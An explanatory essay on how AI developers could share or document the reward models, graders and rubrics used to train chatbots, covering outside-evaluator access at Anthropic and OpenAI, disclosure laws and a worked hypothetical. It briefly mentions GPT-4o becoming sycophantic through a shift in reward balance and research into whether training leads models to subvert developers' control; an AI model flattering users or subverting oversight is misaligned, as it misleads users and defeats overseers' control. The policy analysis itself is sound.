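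In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give independent evaluators employee-level access and let them examine a model's alignment during training. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in October. CNA reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

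Those exclusions don't mention reward models or rubrics, so METR could presumably examine them. It couldn't see preference data from customers, which would make it harder to trace a bias to its source. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three planned levels have less freedom, since they carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish.

OpenAI's first agreements came in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that, depending on the evaluation, assessors may receive source code, training and evaluation data, and unfinished versions of models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the project most relevant to scorers. Six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, studying, among other questions, whether training gives models an incentive to subvert their developers'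 control. That question would be hard to answer without learning what training rewards.

OpenAI can still withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and it chooses which staff Apollo can interview, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the article quotes these terms from Apollo's announcement. A reward model is clearly intellectual property, so OpenAI could use that exception to withhold what a scorer audit needs.

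Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but concluded that the program doesn't fulfil Altman's pledge. Apollo did win the right to explain the limits of its work in public, so if OpenAI withholds its scorers, readers may at least learn that it did.

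An auditor's time limit matters as much as their permissions. Mother Jones reports that investigators of the Hugging Face attack had only six days on site. In a week, an auditor could read a rubric and check its weights, but couldn't run a full set of tests on a reward model.

### Documentation and legal duties

A company can describe a scorer without sharing it. Lambert and colleagues recommend Reward Reports, which document reinforcement learning systems and which they and others proposed in 2022. They see the reports as a way to refine training goals while a system is in use, and suggest checking whether the instructions to raters had the intended effect on the model.

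A useful report on a chatbot would name the base model, describe the raters and their instructions, and list the reward signals with their rough balance. OpenAI's account of why GPT-4o became sycophantic resembles part of such a report, though OpenAI wrote it after a failure and left out how the signals were weighted. Documentation discloses little to a rival, apart from details such as the number of comparisons. Its main weakness is that readers have to take the company's word for all of it.

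Researchers at Stanford and other universities run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates large developers on how many of 100 listed items they disclose. It lets customers and journalists compare companies, and a poor result is embarrassing. But the index covers disclosure in general, so a company could do well while keeping every scorer private.

No EU, California or New York law on advanced AI requires a developer to publish a reward model or rubric. The EU's AI Act comes closest, requiring developers of general-purpose models to document their training methods and main design choices, including what the model is designed to optimise for, and to give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. The office could reasonably ask about reward signals as part of this, but the answer would be confidential. The public gets only a summary of the training content. The EU's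 code of practice also calls for outside evaluators of the riskiest models to have appropriate access, without specifying what that means in practice.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are mainly about catastrophic risk. They require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets. According to Lawfare, both laws apply to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, though startups dispute whether this threshold spares them the burden. A separate California law requires a general summary of the data used to develop a generative AI system, which could cover preference data.

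Lawsuits can force more disclosure. New Mexico's case against Meta made public internal arguments about chatbot rules, and California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control. If that case goes far enough, the state could demand documents on how OpenAI rewarded its agents. Anthropic and OpenAI have linked their work with outside evaluators to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary.

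### How the options compare

The number of scores in the hosted-interface row is the rough estimate above, and the other entries assume that the developer carries out each option properly.

| Option | What it reveals | What a rival gains | What a researcher can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method with an example policy | The technique and some of the developer's style | A recipe | Repeat the experiments |
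| Grader that reads its policy at run time | Habits left over from the grader's training | A working grader | Test any policy, including the developer's if it is public |
| Reward model trained on public or purchased data | The choice of data and base model | A scorer to train against | Run any test, but on a substitute |
| Retired scorer | Old priorities, many perhaps still current, and traces of the data | An outdated scorer | Run any test, after the product has changed |
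| Weights trained with differential privacy | General tendencies, with limited traces of single records | A somewhat weaker scorer | Run any test on the real scorer |
| Hosted scores | The score of any answer people submit | A copy, after perhaps 20,000 to 60,000 scores | Run small tests on the real scorer |
| Auditor access | Whatever the auditor can publish | Very little | Rely on the auditor's report |
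| Documentation | The developer's stated aims and methods | A few hints | Compare the stated aims with the chatbot's behaviour |

### One company with three scorers

Suppose a company trains its chatbot with a safety grader, a helpfulness reward model and a product rubric. The grader is an open model that is given a 30-page policy. The reward model learned from 200,000 comparisons, half from customers' conversations and half from paid raters. The rubric lists 15 weighted criteria for tone and length.

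The grader's weights are already public, so the policy is the only secret. The company could publish most of it and hold back the pages on which details about weapons are dangerous. Anyone could then run the same grader with the published pages and look for bad decisions. The company would have to defend its specific examples, which Meta found so damaging. An auditor could read the remaining pages and confirm that the published text matches the text used in training.

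The reward model is the hardest to share because some of its training data comes from customers. The company could instead train and publish a second one using only the 100,000 paid comparisons. By Aouad and colleagues' formula, halving the data lowers the best achievable gain by only about 3%, so the substitute would be nearly as useful to a rival as the original. It might also miss preferences specific to the company's own users. To check, an auditor could score the same 10,000 answers with both models and publish how often the models disagree about which answer is better.

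The product rubric is the easiest to copy because it is 15 lines of text, and it shows the company's commercial priorities most plainly. The company would limit the damage by publishing each version a year after replacing it, provided the new version changes more than the wording.

These three releases would still leave out the balance between the scorers, and OpenAI itself attributed GPT-4o's flattery to a change in that balance. Whenever the company changes the balance, it could explain in a dated public note which signal gained influence and why, and have the auditor check the note against the training code.
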